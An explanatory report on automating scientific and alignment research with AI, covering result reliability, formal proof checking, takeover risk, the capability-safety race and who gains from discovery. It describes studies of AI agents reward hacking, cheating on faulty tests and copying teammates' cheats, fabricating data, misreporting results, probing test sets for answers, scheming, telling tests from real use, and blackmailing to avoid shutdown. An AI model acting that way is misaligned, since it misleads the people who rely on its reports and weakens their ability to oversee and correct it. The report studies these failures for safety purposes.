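Faster research helps people only if its results are reliable, it answers questions that matter, and the systems doing it remain under human control. Misaligned AI could undermine all three. The evidence is strongest for unreliable results, which researchers have measured in several ways, though mostly on tasks done entirely on computers. A system that acted against people could do far more harm, but the case for expecting this relies much more on argument than on experiment.

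### Aiming at the score

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish a sound analysis from a plausible but flawed one, training rewards both. The model may then learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

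Reward hacking is worse than ordinary error because it favours mistakes that pass checks. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and reviewers approve 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They approve 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 64% of the approved hypotheses are true. If the system learns what convinces reviewers and they start approving half of the false hypotheses, that share falls to 15%. A decisive test would still reject the false hypotheses, so the harm is greatest where no such test exists.

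A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for deception. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If the copies then used the style at rates R₁ and R₂, the grader's influence is

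ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive value means the model sided with the grader. The team first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They applied it next to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader's average influence across 14 sets of coding tasks grew during the run. The result changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead.

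The team also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the grader's influence rose from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. The late version had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward.

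This is good evidence that ordinary training can make a model more inclined to do whatever its grader will score highly. It doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because developers normally add safety training. The trend was also weaker on some of the coding tasks. But graders for open-ended research will probably be less reliable than tests of code, so a model will have more opportunities to score well with bad work.

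### Cheating that spreads

Large research projects may use hundreds of agents that build on one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, using about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

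When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

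Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In research, many agents could similarly copy one flawed analysis that passed an automatic check.

The experiments probably overstate how often this would happen, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and no honest program could pass the test. The cheating also stopped when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but two warnings from an honest agent cut this number to 2. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Developers can therefore build models that resist bad examples,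 at least in this setting.

### Unsound papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks closer to real research. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed what a successful paper would have to establish. Each of nine AI agents attempted all 15 projects, with the original code and data, internet access, and no time limit.

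None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed.

A paper counted towards the 114 if it failed a single question on a long list, so the figure doesn't mean that agents invented the results of 114 papers. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the contestants. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A different AI judge also passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

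Misattributed numbers look more like carelessness than deceit, but they can mislead a reader just as badly. They are also harder to catch, because checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of them.

A finished AI-written paper is a poor guide to whether the research behind it is sound. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 computer science papers. The reported results did not match the underlying files in 5% of the first agent's papers, 31% of the second's and 77% of the third's. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated the second agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Scores dropped when reviewers could also inspect the code and records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) ran controlled tests on two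 other systems and also found that code and logs reveal flaws far better than the paper alone.

Some agents make up data when they can't finish a task honestly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that were impossible to complete without misconduct, such as analysing a data file with column headings but no data. Of 231 runs, 15.6% ended in clear misconduct and another 18.6% in flawed work. In the missing-data tasks, all seven models generated data, though some disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated data just as often. The tasks were deliberate traps, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents fabricate data in ordinary projects.

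None of these studies had human researchers do the same tasks, and papers by humans also contain many errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a program that found at least one statistical inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it checked. AI agents may also become more reliable, since companies have a strong reason to fix mistakes that customers notice, though that incentive is weakest for mistakes customers can't detect.

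### A proof and a drug

How much people need to trust an AI system depends on how easily they can check its work. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independently written checker had accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, and Claude had helped write the proof. This overlap matters little because other people ran public checkers on the same files and got the same result, so the theorem would be true even if its author had been trying to deceive everyone.

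Now suppose an AI system claims that a new drug is safe to take for ten years. Imagine that 10% of patients would have a heart attack in that time without the drug, and that the drug raises this to 12%. Under the standard rule for trial sizes, detecting the difference would take

16 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 patients per group

Researchers would have to follow nearly 8,000 people for a decade. Until the trial ended, doctors would have to rely on shorter studies and the system's prediction. Even afterward, they would have to trust that staff had recorded the heart attacks properly and that nobody had left out patients with inconvenient results. A table of real numbers could still be dangerously wrong if it attributed one group's heart attacks to the other.

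Independent researchers could run the trial, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI system's claims. But checking everything this way would use up much of the time that AI saves. If checks take a fifth of a project's time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of five. If people could safely skip half of the checks, the limit would rise to ten. So reliable AI would make research faster even where verification can replace trust.

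Automatic checks can help with empirical papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tests whether a number comes from the experiment the paper describes. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23% of the claims it examined, and most of the uncertified claims that people checked could also be traced to the experiment. The program can't assess whether the experiment was any good.

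Developers can also require evidence before an agent moves on. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but checks confirmed none. After compulsory checks were added to the system, claimed and confirmed successes matched. The same survey warns that AI reviewers tend to overrate papers written by AI, so review by a second model is a weak substitute for checking the evidence directly.

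### What exactly did Lean check?

Making sure that a formal statement matches its intended meaning can be harder than it looks. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its end points.) The table shows three ways to formalise this for a continuous function f on a compact set K.

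| Formal version | What is wrong with it? |
|---|---|
| If K isn't empty, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | Nothing |
| The same, without the condition that K isn't empty | It is false when K is empty |
| For every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) | It is trivially true, because x can equal y |

Lean would accept a correct proof of the last version, but that proof would establish nothing about maxima. Current translation software accepts all three versions as valid formal statements.

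Translation can also hide mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%). Often, Lean couldn't process a step because of a small mistake, so the system revised its translation until Lean accepted it, which removed the mistake.

AI-written proofs raise similar problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that readers must run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically on the code in OpenAI's October release. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena writes that 290 of the results came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

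A formal proof may also cover only some of a paper's results. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which rules out any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that, according to a public build of the code, Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One example is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also state that infinitely many exist.

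In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a different kind of mismatch, between OpenAI's Lean proof and its written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean code still proves the formal statement it contains, but readers who want to learn from the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked each step.

These problems are manageable for a famous conjecture, since experts can vet one statement carefully, as they have with the Riemann hypothesis. Vetting would take much more work if AI systems produced thousands of new definitions and theorems, and it is harder still outside mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that mistakes in the specification cause a substantial share of the problems found when engineers formally verify industrial software. Nobody can completely specify "safe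 for patients", because nobody has a complete model of the human body.

### Choosing the questions

An AI system could produce correct research and still work on the wrong things. Suppose a charity asks it to reduce deaths from malaria, but its training rewarded it for publishable results. It might study a well-understood protein, because experiments on it usually work, and neglect a vaccine that could save far more people. Checking the papers for errors wouldn't reveal the problem, because the results would be correct.

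Evidence that AI systems distort research priorities is indirect. Zhang and colleagues gave their three agents the same 13 broad topics, but one presented a new method in 79% of its papers, while 87% of another's were empirical studies. A laboratory that switched agents might therefore change the kind of research it does without meaning to. Lee and colleagues also found that agents often reduced the scope of the projects scientists gave them.

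Past research may also influence the choice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) discusses the concern that AI systems learn from a literature with too many positive results, because scientists publish failures less often than successes. Systems trained on this literature may propose similarly biased hypotheses, and later systems may then learn from their papers.

Human scientists also follow fashions and funding, so an AI system could choose projects imperfectly and still do better. People can also make the choice themselves. A committee could choose among ten proposals, but if AI systems suggested thousands a week, its members would probably see only a shortlist prepared by another AI system. Alignment would make the shortlist more trustworthy, but wouldn't settle whose priorities it should follow, because patients, companies and governments may want different things from the same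 laboratory.

### Systems that could resist correction

The danger is greater if AI systems can do all the research that people can. Good assumed in 1965 that people would benefit from an ultraintelligent machine only if it was docile. A system that can design better medicines and computers may also be able to design weapons or find flaws in the software that people use to control it. If its aims conflict with people's, it may have a reason to stop them from changing it.

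There could also be an extremely large number of such systems. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continue for another ten years, then for every AI system we can run today, we could run more AI systems than there are people in the world. No human organisation could directly supervise the work of that many systems.

Even a small risk of takeover could outweigh the benefits. Clancy's estimates imply that a year of science is worth about 8 to 11 days of the world's wellbeing. If we crudely scale this up, a century of science is worth two to three years. For anyone who values humanity's future at 1,000 years of present wellbeing, a 0.3% chance of losing it would cancel that gain. Clancy's figures come from ordinary science and may not apply to such rapid progress, but they illustrate why people who think takeover is unlikely may still want strong evidence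 of alignment.

One objection is that research ability doesn't give a system control of factories, power stations or armies. The need for equipment and physical experiments would slow a hostile AI system as well as a helpful one, which makes a sudden takeover less likely. But people who want faster science have a reason to give AI systems more laboratories and robots, which would remove some of that protection.

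Another objection is that a system trained to please its grader would stay obedient while people controlled the grader. That may be true of some systems, but Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model's behaviour is hard to predict when nobody is grading it or when the grader is flawed. Tests may not show how it would behave then, because a model could behave well only when it expects a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

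These findings support parts of the argument, but they don't show how likely an AI takeover is. Proof checkers are little help with this risk, because a checker like Lean can verify a hostile system's proof but can't detect what else the system did while it was working.

### Tools without goals

People might avoid some of these dangers by building research systems that don't pursue goals. AlphaFold is one example, since biologists make all the decisions. Its developers can compare its predictions with protein structures measured in laboratories, and it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Such tools have no plans that could conflict with anyone's, but they can still make mistakes, and people can misuse them.

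A narrow tool, however, does only one step of research. In Benjamin Jones's model with θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over more than half of the human tasks. Many narrow tools together might do this, but people would still have to choose among them, combine their results and decide what to try next.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and several colleagues proposed a broader alternative in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting on its own. It would generate theories that fit the data, estimate how probable each one is, and combine their predictions:

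P(answer | data) = Σ_T P(answer | T) · P(T | data)

where T stands for each theory in turn. Suppose there are two theories of how a drug works. One is 60% likely and gives a 10% chance that the drug damages the liver, while the other is 40% likely and gives a 50% chance. The system should then report a risk of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 26%. A system trained to please its users might just tell them that the drug is safe. Bengio and the other proposers also suggest using Scientist AI to estimate whether another system's planned action would cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high.

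The calculation is easy with two theories, but a real system would have to approximate it over an enormous number. Errors in the approximation could make the system overconfident, especially about questions that differ from its training data. An honest probability would also be hard to verify if the event was rare or many years away.

A more basic difficulty is that science requires action. If researchers repeatedly ask Scientist AI which experiment to do next, and robots automatically carry out each one it suggests, the whole system behaves much like an agent. Having people approve each experiment would keep them in control but slow the work down, so companies may prefer agents that can finish a project alone. Scientist AI looks most promising for explaining data and checking other systems' plans, where people can use its answers without letting it run the laboratory.

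### Why alignment isn't enough

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient, because aligned AI would not solve all of humanity's other problems. For example, an aligned system could still serve people who intend to seize power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect aligned superintelligence to help with many of the problems that rapid progress brings. But some of those problems, such as new weapons, may arrive before superintelligence does. Others can be solved only in advance. For example, rival governments might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but once one of them is ahead, it would have much less reason to agree.

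## Can automated research make alignment keep pace?

AI agents can already speed up alignment research when a test can score the results. They are much less proven at other alignment work, such as judging whether a new model is safe enough to use. AI is also speeding up capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. Unless alignment research speeds up too, companies may build systems that nobody knows how to align.

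### From Superalignment to automated researchers

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to work out how to align far more capable systems. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic, which has since run some of the most detailed experiments with automated alignment researchers.

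One experiment used a problem that the Superalignment team had also studied. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, so researchers test a small-scale version in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, often wrongly, and the strong model had to learn from those judgements. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

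PGR = (a − w)/(c − w)

where w is the weak model's accuracy, a is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and c is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total and could check their score on the test set as often as they liked. Some agents changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' cheats, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

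The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, so its success wasn't due only to cheating or luck. But when the team tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents did better when people gave each of them a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they converged on a few similar ideas. Jack Clark argued in Import AI (2026) that choosing directions was the only meaningful role people had left in the experiment.

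A larger study suggests that agents may not always need that help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team kept one test for each kind of misbehaviour secret from them. The best-scoring methods improved results on all ten secret tests.

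The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods for each failure while the researchers could not revise their ideas. In a fairer comparison, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own. The two sets did about equally well.

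All ten models retrained with the agents' methods got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, but none of the drops was large enough to fail the team's capability check. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had retested the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to the original plan of having a model align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

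### The circularity objection

The proposal to automate alignment research looks circular. People want AI's help because they can't yet show that powerful AI systems are trustworthy, but they would have to trust the systems that do the research.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) replies that the first automated researchers only need to match the best human alignment researchers, which should be easier to achieve safely than superintelligence. People also don't have to trust an AI system about results they can test.

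Carlsmith separates experimental alignment research from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by reasoning and argument. For example, an experiment can show whether punishing a model for writing down bad intentions stops the bad behaviour or merely hides it, but no experiment available today can settle whether a theory of how future systems will form goals is correct. Scientists have a good record of judging experimental work, while philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about many of their central questions.

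Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the system's help. If a method of checking worked in many such cases, people would have some reason to trust it where they didn't know the answer.

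This answers the strict version of the objection, because trust can grow in steps. It works less well if a model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Such a model could do honest work on questions that people can check and sabotage the rest, or pretend to be less capable than it is.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, worries more about honest mistakes. In a 2025 essay, *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argues that companies will probably ask early AI systems to solve alignment, receive plausible but wrong answers, and accept them because nobody can tell they are wrong. Measures to contain a scheming model would not prevent this.

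Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a similar argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). As with reward hacking, training on human approval favours mistakes that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that human colleagues rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. And a large volume of research puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

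Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high.

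In most sciences, later experiments would expose such a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, researchers might discover it only after a company had deployed a dangerous system. They don't estimate how likely this is. Their argument is strongest for overall safety judgements and much weaker for tasks like those in the Anthropic experiments, where a test measures whether a method works.

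### Does good behaviour carry over?

Developers can train and test models only in situations they can create, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. Recent human-led research gives mixed evidence on whether it does.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

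A quite different set of training examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, probably because it had learned principles that applied beyond the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

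The team also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories of AI systems behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after training them on documents describing different principles. The models could end up with different values, which suggests that earlier training affects what a model learns from later examples.

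Despite these successes, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen a version of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did, so training on the test can hide a problem without fixing it.

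Alignment problems are also becoming harder to spot from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted towards detecting misbehaviour that never appears in the text. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considered most models at the time fairly well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

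### The race between capability and safety

Suppose AI makes capability research s times as fast and safety research t times as fast. At today's pace, a certain level of capability would take C years to reach, and the research needed to make it safe would take S years. The capability then arrives after C/s years. The amount of safety research still undone at that point, measured in years of work at today's pace, is

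gap = S − C·t/s

The table uses invented values of 10 years for C and 12 for S.

| s | t | Capability arrives after | Safety research still undone | Time needed to finish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 2 years' worth | 2 years |
| 10 | 2 | 1 year | 10 years' worth | 5 years |
| 10 | 5 | 1 year | 7 years' worth | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 10 | 1 year | 2 years' worth | about 10 weeks |
| 10 | 20 | 1 year | None | Finished about 5 months early |

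When t is below s, AI leaves more safety research undone than there would be without it. When t equals s, the same amount of work is left, but finishing it takes a tenth of the time. A company might accept a delay of ten weeks more readily than one of two years, although it would also have less time to notice the gap. When t is above s, the gap shrinks, and in this example it disappears once t reaches 1.2 times s.

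A tenfold speed-up in capability research is possible but far from certain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress could reach that pace about 18 months after AI takes over all AI R&D. Their calculation uses central estimates of how quickly returns to research diminish and assumes nothing else slows the work. METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Safety research has no comparable index for estimating t.

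There are good reasons to expect t to be below s. Benchmarks quickly show whether a model has become more capable. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately judge capability by revenue, while judgements of alignment depend on fallible people. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each safety experiment slow. People may also have to do some alignment research, and by Amdahl's law that part would limit t, however good the AI systems become.

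Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Companies also have commercial reasons to make AI reliable at work that is hard to check, and any methods they develop could help safety research.

Unnoticed mistakes make t look higher than it is. If t appeared to be 12 in the example, the company would believe it had finished the safety research just in time. But if a quarter of that research was wrong, three years' worth would be missing.

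### Giving safety research more time

A company could reserve more computing power for safety research, as OpenAI promised in 2023. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also provide some. Suppose a company raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 20%, and the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. Safety research becomes twice as fast, while capability research slows by only about 8%. If s was 10 and t was 5, the gap falls from seven years' worth of work to just over one. The effect is large because safety started with a small share. But extra computing power would help much less with questions where people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

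Releasing models later would give outside researchers and the public more time to prepare, but it wouldn't necessarily slow capability research, because companies can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider rules for development as well as release, including limits on how much capability may increase within a given period. Smaller increases in capability would also help automated alignment, because each generation of automated researchers would have to assess a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

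During a pause in capability research, s would fall to zero while safety research continued. The best time to pause is uncertain. If AI made safety research five times as fast, seven years' worth at today's pace would take 1.4 years. Waiting until AI is better at research would therefore make a pause more productive, but would also mean living with more powerful models and relying on them more. Carlsmith argues that automated research could be useful even if it failed to solve alignment, because it might produce evidence of danger strong enough to persuade people to slow down.

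If a company paused alone, competitors could overtake it, and they might be less careful about safety. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify agreements before anyone needs them, and ways for data centres to stop particular AI research projects. They also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

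## Who would capture the gains from automated discovery?

In the past, innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and nearly all the rest went to users. But users in poorer countries often had to wait decades for them. Automated research could change this pattern if a few organisations own the best systems and nobody else can quickly copy what those systems discover.

### What innovators have kept

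In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from innovation goes to the innovators, using data on American business from 1948 to 2001. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can at first keep its price up and take the saving as profit. Once rivals copy the method or the patent expires, competition pushes the price down and customers get the saving instead. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits and prices, and estimated that innovators started with about 7% of the gain and that this share shrank by about 20% a year.

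If an innovation brings the same benefit every year, the innovator's share of its total value is roughly

share = a·r/(r + d)

where a is the initial share, d is the rate at which it shrinks, and r is the discount rate, or how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. A discount rate of about 9% reproduces Nordhaus's overall estimate of 2.2%.

That figure is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements from public research and better management that nobody tried to sell. The share for a patented drug is probably much higher. The data also end before today's largest internet companies became dominant. Even 2% of a $10 trillion gain would be $200 billion.

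Applied to AI, the formula implies that if innovators kept half of the initial gain and their share shrank at a rate of 5% a year, they would end up with about 32% of the total. If they instead kept 7% at first, and AI helped rivals copy so quickly that this share shrank at a rate of 50% a year, they would get only about 1%.

### How long poorer countries waited

Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show which users benefited, or when. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. It fitted a curve to each technology's use in each country. A curve that starts later means a longer adoption lag, and a lower curve means less intensive use.

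On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The average lag was 130 years for mechanised spinning, 49 for the telephone and 6 for the internet, and lags shortened most in poorer countries. The estimates probably exaggerate how much lags shortened, because nobody could yet have measured a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 1983.

Once a technology arrived, non-Western countries used it about half as intensively as Western ones, and this gap was wider for newer technologies. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in adoption and use account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. So an AI research system could reach every country within months and still do little for those with few laboratories to use it in.

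HIV treatment is an example of a discovery that reached poor patients late. In 1996, doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with a combination of three drugs. Within four years, deaths from AIDS-related illnesses in those countries had fallen by 84%, according to Tweel's *A Dollar A Day*. Yet five years after the treatment appeared, only 2% of patients in developing countries were getting it. A year's supply cost at least $10,000, while GDP per person in developing countries ranged from $140 to $6,190, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2000).

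The drugs were inexpensive to make. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the combination to MSF for $350 a year and to governments for $600 (MSF, *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day*, 2001). Cipla could do this because India then granted patents only on ways of making drugs, not on the drugs themselves. The table combines Tweel's prices up to 2005 with a later figure from *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices*.

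| Year | Typical yearly price in developing countries | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000–15,000 | – |
| 2001 | about $1,000 | Patent holders gave discounts to pilot projects |
| 2003 | about $350 | Generic manufacturers entered the market |
| 2005 | $140 | The Clinton Health Access Initiative helped to organise that market |
| 2007 | about $90 | Prices of generic drugs kept falling |

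Large-scale treatment began only in 2003, seven years later than in rich countries. The number of people on treatment worldwide grew from about 300,000 in 2002 to 3 million in late 2007.

Besides price, a shortage of doctors was an obstacle. Ford, Calmy and Mills (2011) note in *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* that Malawi had a hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, so nurses had to take over much of the work. Poorer countries also kept using stavudine, a cheap drug that rich countries had gradually abandoned because of its side effects. Faster discovery would have done little for these patients, who needed a cheap copy of an existing treatment and somebody to give it to them.

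### Chips and the best models

Anyone can reuse a published discovery, but two laboratories can't use the same chip at the same time. Owners of chips and models can therefore charge for the ability to make discoveries, even if they keep little of the value of each discovery.

Access to computing power is already very unequal. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites a survey in which only 10% of scientists had state-of-the-art hardware. It also reports that 5% of AI researchers in Africa have enough computing power for complex work. Some researchers there wait six days for a result that researchers in the richest countries get in half an hour.

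Renting a model over the internet avoids some of this inequality if suppliers compete. GPT-6 Astra did physics calculations that would have taken a leading expert up to a day, for less than $3 each. If a day of the expert's time is worth $600, the customer keeps more than 99% of the value of a calculation that would have taken the full day. OpenAI could charge far more if no other model could do the work.

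Competition among AI suppliers could shrink AI's share of research budgets. In Benjamin Jones's model with θ = −1, suppose AI raises productivity 100-fold on tasks that now take a third of the budget, and its price reflects its low cost. Laboratories would spend less than 5% of their budgets on those tasks. Most of the money would go to inputs that were still scarce, such as technicians, equipment and hospitals that run trials. A monopoly supplier would earn much more, because laboratories can't skip those tasks and might pay nearly as much as the old methods cost.

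### Models and findings that companies keep

A company may earn more by using its strongest model than by selling access to it. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP both came from internal models. Other mathematicians could read the results but couldn't use those models on their own problems.

Theorems are hard to profit from directly, but drug molecules can be patented. A company with an unreleased model that was very good at biology could search thousands of possible drug targets, patent the most promising molecules and leave competitors with the rest. The molecules would still need clinical trials, which cost far more than the search and which AI companies have little experience running. The company would therefore have a reason to sell access to its model or work with drug companies, which would want a share of the profits.

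Secrecy about how to build better AI could matter more than secrecy about any one drug, because each improvement in AI helps with the next. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, such as giving people time to fix a flaw in cryptography, but outsiders may be unable to tell when the reasons are commercial instead.

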